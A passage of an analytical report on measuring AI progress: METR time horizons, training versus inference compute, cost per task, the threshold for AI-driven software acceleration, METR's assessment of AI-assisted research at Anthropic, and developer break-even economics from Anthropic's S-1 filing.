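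The other main record comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times per task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

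Over the long run, the time horizon doubled every six to seven months, which is 3.3-fold to 4-fold growth a year. Growth since 2024 has been much faster, though the measured rate depends on the tasks. METR's original task set gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, gave 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

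The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. On the original tasks, METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months later. The second estimate is about double the first, but its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. According to METR's notes on the method's limits, most of the longer tasks have no human timings, only estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the speed-up in 2025 could be partly an error.

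The tasks have also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that completes almost every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR's data can therefore support the claim that growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, but can't show whether the speed-up continued through 2026.

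The compute data end at about the same point, because nobody has published training-compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Developers' total compute budgets are a poor substitute because they also cover experiments and serving customers.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

One pair of models suggests that capability can rise while training compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. OpenAI built GPT-5 by expanding the post-training of a smaller model. It still scores 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

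We can roughly convert those points into compute. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are scored on both that scale and the ECI, and based on their scores, 0.39 units equals about 8.8 ECI points. A gain of 12.4 points would then have required about 26 times GPT-4.5's training compute with unchanged methods. The 0.39 figure is based on three model families, and using each family separately gives estimates from 13 to about 250 times.

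The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 overstates the progress OpenAI made in five months. GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model to use as the baseline, and o1, a reasoning model released two months before it, scored 5 points higher. OpenAI's best model in April 2025, o3, scored 147.1, only 2.9 points below GPT-5, which came out four months later. Some of the gap also reflects inference compute, since GPT-5 can reason at length and GPT-4.5 doesn't. Some may reflect distillation from GPT-4.5, as with o3.

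### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Some people argue from the faster growth in time horizons that capability depends less on compute than previously thought. Before 2024, time horizons and training compute both grew by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Horizons then began to grow about tenfold a year, while compute stayed on its old trend. If the old relationship had held, compute would also have grown about tenfold a year. They conclude that developers must have found a way to raise capability with much less additional compute.

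Horizons and compute are measured in different units, so the argument depends on how their relationship changed, not on 10 being larger than 3 or 4. Using Epoch AI's growth rate of 5 times a year for training compute makes the difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The likely explanation is reinforcement learning, which initially used a very small share of training compute. Suppose pre-training takes 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The first two increases could produce large gains while less than doubling total compute, but the third would multiply the total by about 5.5.

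On this account, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a substantial part of the budget, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. In its 2025 analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 probably would not use less compute than GPT-4.5. The ECI shows no slowdown so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. Without training-compute estimates for 2026, we can't tell whether developers found further gains that needed little compute or paid for the larger training runs.

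Even if developers run out of reinforcement learning gains that need little compute, they could later find another method that uses little compute at first. Epoch AI compares the size of the advance from reasoning models to that of the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Two such advances in about seven years are too few to predict when the next will come.

### Compute at the time of use

Reasoning models let developers substitute inference compute for training compute. Before answering, they write a long sequence of intermediate steps, and each extra token uses more compute. In these steps, they can break a problem into parts, try an approach and correct their mistakes.

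A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters illustrates the trade-off between training compute and reasoning compute. It uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and a 50,000-token answer takes 10¹⁶. Suppose the developer could get the same improvement as the longer answer gives by using 100 times as much training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. By the Chinchilla recipe, the new model would have ten times as many parameters, so a 500-token answer would take 10¹⁵ FLOP. The larger training run would use an extra 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and save 9 × 10¹⁵ on each question. Longer reasoning therefore uses less compute in total until the model has answered about 110 billion questions, which would take under four months at a billion questions a day.

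The philosopher Toby Ord argues that many of the recent gains came from this exchange. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) summarises his argument and replies to it. Ord holds that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, so users get the benefit only if somebody pays for those outputs. Developers can spread the cost of a training run over all their customers, but inference costs recur with every use.

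Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its accuracy on a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Without rounding the ratio to one half, the figure is about 4,300. Later comparisons, between o1 and o3 and between o3 and GPT-5, were broadly consistent with Ord's estimate.

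Ord expects the total cost of frontier AI to become a constraint. In a related analysis of METR's tasks, he calculated that o3 cost $350 per hour of human work on tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, more than a person would charge. For GPT-5, the figure rose from $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks.

Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs produce many of the gains, but expects the extra cost to be temporary for any given task, because developers learn to reach the same capability with smaller models and shorter reasoning, and chips get cheaper. It estimates that together these changes cut the cost by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also considers the o1 charts weak evidence, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute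 axis, and later research found that the slope of returns can differ more than twofold between training methods.

This reply is convincing for a fixed task but doesn't fully answer Ord's concern about progress. If each year's record takes more inference than the last, the newest capability can stay expensive even as every older one becomes cheap. The fall in cost could also slow. Epoch AI notes that very small models may never work well as general agents, and that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

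A higher cost per task isn't necessarily a problem either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI may cost more because it uses more compute on the same job, or because it is doing bigger jobs. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that would take a person an hour and cost $100. If its successor costs $50 for the same job, the cost has risen from 5% to 50% of the person's pay. If the successor instead does a ten-hour, $1,000 job for $50, the ratio is still 5%.

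Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the second pattern. Among tasks that models completed, cost relative to human pay did not rise with task length. At the horizon for 80% success, the models cost much less than people, even counting failed attempts. With spending capped at a fraction of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. This is the best evidence against Ord's explanation of the recent gains, but it shares the problems that time horizons have with long tasks, and it doesn't cover tasks that models can complete only at much higher cost.

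### The price of a fixed score

If recent gains came mainly from inference spending, progress should look much slower at a fixed price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the price of a complete benchmark run for each model by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available token prices. They then regressed that price on the model's score and the date, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

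The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of about 12 per year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the central estimate was also about 5, but there were only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from 0.7, which would be a price rise, to 32.

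To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for profit because any company can download and offer them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. The rest of the overall price decline comes from the difference between open-weight models and the full sample, and probably reflects competition.

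| Yearly fall in price | Total | Hardware | Algorithms | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.4× | 3.2× | 1.2× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 1.4× | 3.3× | 2.5× |

Both benchmarks imply algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year, although the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. This progress includes gains from better data and distillation. Tadepalli treats the agreement with pre-training estimates as a reason to use both kinds of estimate in a single measure of efficiency.

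The result depends heavily on which models the regression includes. When it includes all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the algorithmic figure for GPQA Diamond drops from 3.2 to 0.85, which would mean no progress. Leaving out the other models is reasonable because buyers care most about the best-value ones, but the estimate of about 3 then applies only to those models and not to the typical model.

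Running the best model has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a benchmark run for record-setting models grew by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This can happen even while inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI reportedly spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

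The share of progress that came from higher spending varies by subject. Among the best-value models, holding price constant reduces the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond by 48%, but by only 15% on the mathematics test and 19% on software repair. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise inference costs. This explanation conflicts with Ord's view that reinforcement learning improves results mainly through longer outputs.

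Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for price made no difference to the estimated rate of progress. But prices rose over time, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time. The 48% figure therefore applies to models at many price levels, and we know much less about how much of the frontier's progress came from higher spending.

### Price per token and price per task

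Estimates from price indexes vary even more than those from these regressions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It found that the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The posted prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

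A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7. Much of the gap with other estimates reflects what each one tracks:

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest cost of completing tasks at a fixed level | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Zhu | Lowest token price among models above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6× to 2.3× |
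| Zhu | Token prices of all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Price per token also does not capture changes in how many tokens a task takes. The rate of decline depends on the period too, since the index did not fall between January and July 2026. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the decline shrank to 29% a year and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

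The price per completed task matters more to buyers, but the evidence on it is poor. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* concluded that this price had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's November revision withdraws that conclusion and finds only that the data do not establish a decline. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. They also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

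### Comparing two models by cost per solved task

A direct way to compare two models is to run both on the same tasks and divide the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. Epoch AI's reply to Ord provides most of the figures for one such comparison. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of about 8.6, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so total cost fell by a factor of about 3.

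If we assume round figures of 300 problems and $4 per million tokens for o4-mini, the threefold saving implies a price of about $11.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.2.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 43 million | 5 million |
| Total cost | $172 | $57 |
| Problems solved | 81 | 81 |
| Cost per solved problem | $2.12 | $0.71 |
| With $1 of human checking per answer | $5.83 | $4.41 |

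A threefold fall over eight months equals about a fivefold fall over a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range. The last row shows why a customer may notice a much smaller fall. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* lists price, compute used and the chance of success as what determines a model's cost per successful task, and adds that a business must also pay for its employees' time. If somebody has to check all 300 answers, the threefold saving shrinks to 1.3-fold.

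Comparing models with different success rates is harder. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, reports average costs per task of $8.46 for GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 for a GLM model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Astra costs at least 154 times as much per attempt, so the GLM model would be cheaper per solved task unless its success rate were less than 1/154 of Astra's. But cost per solved task is an average, so it doesn't show which tasks only Astra can solve. For those, Astra's cost is better compared with what a person would charge. METR (2026) likewise considers money a more natural unit than time for comparing the effort of AI agents and people.

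## Judging whether AI-assisted research can sustain software progress

AI agents can now do much of the programming behind AI research, so software progress might continue without ever-larger budgets. A developer uses its best model to speed up research, and the research makes training and inference more efficient. The next model is then either more capable or cheaper to run, and if it is cheaper, the developer can run more copies of it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each model does more of the work, so the next one arrives sooner. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which strictly means that AI designs and builds its own successor without human help.

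Research also tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out. The loop speeds up if the amount of research that better software makes possible grows faster than the amount the next improvement requires, and fades if it grows more slowly.

### The threshold

The exponent r measures the returns to software research. If A is software efficiency and E is all the research effort spent so far, A grows in proportion to E^r. Doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. That is 2.4 times as much if r is 0.8 and 1.7 times as much if r is 1.25.

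Now suppose that research input, the effort a developer supplies each month, rises in step with software efficiency. This would happen if AI did all the research and software that was twice as efficient let the developer run twice as many copies on the same chips. At every stage of a doubling, research input would then be twice as high as at the same stage of the previous doubling. Time is effort divided by input, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next four go as follows:

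| Months per doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.3 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Third | 17.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 24.0 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Ratio of each to the last | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For r = 1.25, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. No software can be infinitely efficient, so r has to fall at some point, and the formula can only describe the early part of the process.

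The threshold of 1 applies only if research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. It will rise more slowly while people still do part of the work, or if researchers must share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. If doubling software efficiency multiplies research input by 2^λ, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/λ. With λ at 0.5, r would have to exceed 2. λ could be greater than 1 if better software lets the developer run more copies of the AI and also makes each copy a better researcher.

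### Estimating r from past progress

If software efficiency and cumulative research effort have both grown exponentially, r is the number of times efficiency doubled in a year divided by the number of times cumulative effort doubled. It is greater than 1 if efficiency grew faster than cumulative effort.

Any uncertainty about past software progress therefore carries over to r. Suppose cumulative research effort has doubled every year. The rates of software progress from earlier sections then give very different answers:

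| Software progress per year | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3×, learning methods at fixed compute | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| 3×, the rounded 2024 estimate | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| 10×, Epoch AI's review | 3.3 | 0.62 |

Scale dependence lowers r because some of the measured progress came from running the same methods with more compute. Crediting those gains to research overstates what further research would achieve if compute stopped growing. r also depends on how research effort is defined. If effort includes compute for experiments, it has probably grown faster than the number of researchers. If effort grew fourfold a year instead of twofold, every r in the table would halve, and software progress of 3 times a year would give an r of 0.79, which is below the threshold.

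Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Forethought's 2025 model of the loop, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range and 0.6 times as long at the high end. The range is too wide to be much use for forecasting, so the speed of research at companies that already rely heavily on AI is more informative.

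### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use.

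METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15 points.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the possible error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other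 developers do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks and draws on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with 0.3 from software and 0.25 from compute. If Anthropic started with the same split and compute's contribution did not change, multiplying the total by 1.9 would raise software's contribution to about 0.8, more than two and a half times its old level.

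METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI added 80% of the old rate and other changes added 20%. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

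AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it might soon. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But METR says it isn't confident in its current view of the possible bottlenecks, which changed several times as more information came in.

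The result went against METR's expectations. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. The team is therefore less likely to have found a speed-up because it was looking for one.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider could have combined with the headcount data to make a rough estimate of r at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly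 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety.

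### Anthropic's own figures

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

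The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

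Later figures were closer to METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gives 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer, unreleased models. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore comes from better data on the same period and doesn't show that research sped up between the two estimates.

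Anthropic has also published or shared other measures of how much AI helps its researchers:

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8× | Work other than coding, and the value of each line |
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | The speed of the rest of the work |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12× | Time spent waiting for training runs |
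| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9× | Work whose results are hard to check |

The first three describe inputs to research, and the last describes its output. The last is much smaller than the first and third, but it doesn't contradict them. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for chips to run them, and all ten may fail.

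Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates the effect of AI on research from the volume of code. He assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before AI, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about conciseness matters a good deal. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, 8 times as much code doubles output. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output grows only 1.6-fold.

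The 26% figure is hard to convert into a research speed-up. It rose from under 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35. The current speed-up could be well above that, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If Claude did 90% of the work, the same calculation would give a speed-up of 10. Most of the benefit from full automation would come near the end, when AI takes over the last and probably hardest tasks. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those of the past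 year.

The staff estimates are the weakest evidence. They come from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the average of 12 was double what staff had reported a few months before for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. But the same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

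Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes a 30 November essay in which Anthropic's Amodei writes that no AI system can yet run the loop without people, though one "may be capable of it in the near future". McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its models are improving.

### One rise in speed, or a speed that keeps rising

A feedback loop that will soon fade can still double the pace of software progress. Suppose a developer's research input has doubled every year for a long time, so its cumulative effort has too. AI then makes a one-time doubling in every researcher's productivity. At first, cumulative effort grows at twice its old rate, and so does software efficiency, whatever the value of r. As the total builds up, each month's work adds a smaller share to it. After one year, software is improving at 1.33 times its old rate,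 and after two years at 1.14 times. Eventually it improves at its old rate again, one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Research input would have to quadruple every year to maintain the doubled pace. AI assistance would have to keep improving quickly to maintain that pace, and even faster to increase it. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings are compatible with this judgment, because AI can cause most of a doubling in speed without producing further increases by itself.

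The doubling may also have another cause. A blogger's comment on METR's study, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the capability trend for OpenAI's models also became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak at the time to help much with research. The trend for Anthropic's models did not change until late 2025. Each company's trend sped up only once, so Anthropic's later speed-up could come from the same advance in reinforcement learning.

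This is a serious objection to METR's attribution. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. However, OpenAI's trend has stayed at its steeper slope for two years, so a new training method can evidently support a faster pace for that long. Ruling out training compute as the cause also leaves the question open, because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of that compute. METR could account for this because it saw compute figures for the separate parts of training, but readers can't.

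If AI assistance were the main cause, other developers with strong coding agents should be speeding up too, but OpenAI shows little sign of this. Its scores have risen at a steady rate, and Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets its results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI could still be speeding up internally, since its unreleased models could be ahead of the public trend, as Anthropic's are. Anthropic's index may also be more sensitive to the relevant skills. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks it probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

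Part of Anthropic's acceleration could also be a one-time jump from a larger model. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, which came out later but belongs to a smaller family, scored only 1 point above that trend. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's data quite well. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation because the newest unreleased models continued the steeper trend.

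We need several more readings to tell these possibilities apart. The table compares a one-time jump of 6 points, a single rise in speed from 15 to 29 points a year, and that same rise followed by further increases in speed of 20% (an invented figure) every half-year.

| Points gained | One jump | One rise in speed | Speed that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year before the change | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
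| First half-year after | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Second half-year after | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Third half-year after | 7.5 | 14.5 | 20.9 |

A jump alone, a steady speed and a rising speed look almost the same in the first half-year after the change. In the second half-year, the jump stands out, but a rising speed is only 2.9 points ahead of a steady one, a gap that errors in the scores could hide. After the third, the gap is 9.3 points. Anthropic's break came in October 2025, so the data cover just over a year since then. That is enough to count against a jump alone, but not to show whether the speed is still rising. METR mentions evidence, which it cannot publish, that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

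Accelerating progress would be evidence for the loop only if the developer's compute and headcount had not also begun to grow faster. Researchers should date each model from the day most staff could use it, since an unreleased model can speed up research months before the public sees it. If the loop is working, progress should quicken some time after each better model comes into use. The index also needs harder tasks. Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks, and a test that has become too easy can make accelerating progress look steady.

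Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The wait is too short to measure how much AI-assisted research speeds up capability growth, though Amodei calls it an experiment. Even if all capability research stopped for two weeks, the index would fall behind by only about 1.1 points. METR's chart includes two pairs of models that differ by more than that, though dprkay believes the models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model.

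## Working out whether a developer earns back its spending

A developer has to pay for research before it can sell the result, whether people or AI agents do the work. To judge whether sales cover that cost, we can treat each model as an investment that earns a margin on every sale until a better model replaces it. The margin is the price minus the cost of running the model for the customer (the serving cost). The developer earns back its spending if these margins add up to more than the cost of developing the model.

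A company can earn back what it spent on each model and still lose money every year, because it is also paying for the next model, which may cost more than the current one earns.

### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Suppose a developer spends a year building each model and sells it during the following year. Each model costs three times as much as the one before. It brings in $2.50 of sales for every dollar of development cost, and the developer keeps 80% of that after serving costs. Each dollar of development therefore earns back $2. In billions of dollars, the company's first four years look like this:

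| Year | Margin from the model on sale | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 (model A) | −1 |
| 2 | 2 (model A) | 3 (model B) | −1 |
| 3 | 6 (model B) | 9 (model C) | −3 |
| 4 | 18 (model C) | 27 (model D) | −9 |

Models A, B and C make profits of $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion, yet the company loses $14 billion over the four years, and its losses grow with its sales.

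Let R be the margin a model earns over its life divided by its development cost, and let g be the development cost of the next model divided by that of this one. A model is profitable if R is greater than 1. The company breaks even only if R is at least g, and R must be somewhat higher to cover overheads. Here R is 2 and g is 3, so the model is profitable but the company does not break even.

How long a model keeps selling matters as much as its margin. If sales are spread evenly over a year and a rival releases a better model that ends them after six months, R falls to 1 and the models themselves stop making a profit.

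The break-even value of R also depends on how long the developer waits for its money. If development spending grows by a factor of G a year and the margins arrive T years after the spending that produced them, R has to be at least G^T:

| Growth in development spending | 6-month wait | 12-month wait | 18-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3× a year | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
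| 4× a year | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The company in the example could become profitable by holding its development budget steady. In year 5, model D would earn $54 billion while the next model cost $27 billion, leaving a profit nearly twice the losses so far. But if rivals kept increasing their budgets, their models might replace model D early and take its sales. AI-assisted research could make the next model cheaper to develop, unless the developer spent the savings on a more ambitious model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that this loop, in which AI helps develop the next model, is its core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

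### Anthropic's first halves compared

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, opened its accounts to outsiders on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. In billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
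|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14× |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8× |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3× |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9× |

Over the same period, the operating loss fell from $2.1 billion to $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

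These are totals for the whole company, so we can't calculate each model's profit. Dividing the costs between models would be difficult anyway, because successive versions can share much of their development. But the break-even condition also applies to totals.

After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $10.8 billion. Its other operating costs, including research compute and staff, came to about $11.4 billion, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier. If we count all these costs as development and assume that they pay off a year later, R is 10.8 / 2.1, or about 5.1, and g is 11.4 / 2.1, or about 5.4. Each dollar spent in early 2025 then brought back roughly five dollars, but Anthropic still made a small loss because its spending had grown by a slightly larger factor.

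The estimate of R depends heavily on the one-year wait, which is a guess. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) gives total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. Subtracting first-half expenses leaves about $9.4 billion for the second half, including serving and marketing. If development pays off after six months, R could be as low as 1.15. A shorter wait lowers R and g together, so it doesn't change the company's overall loss. The accounts show that Anthropic was close to breaking even, but not how profitable its individual models were.

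### From an 85% margin to an operating loss

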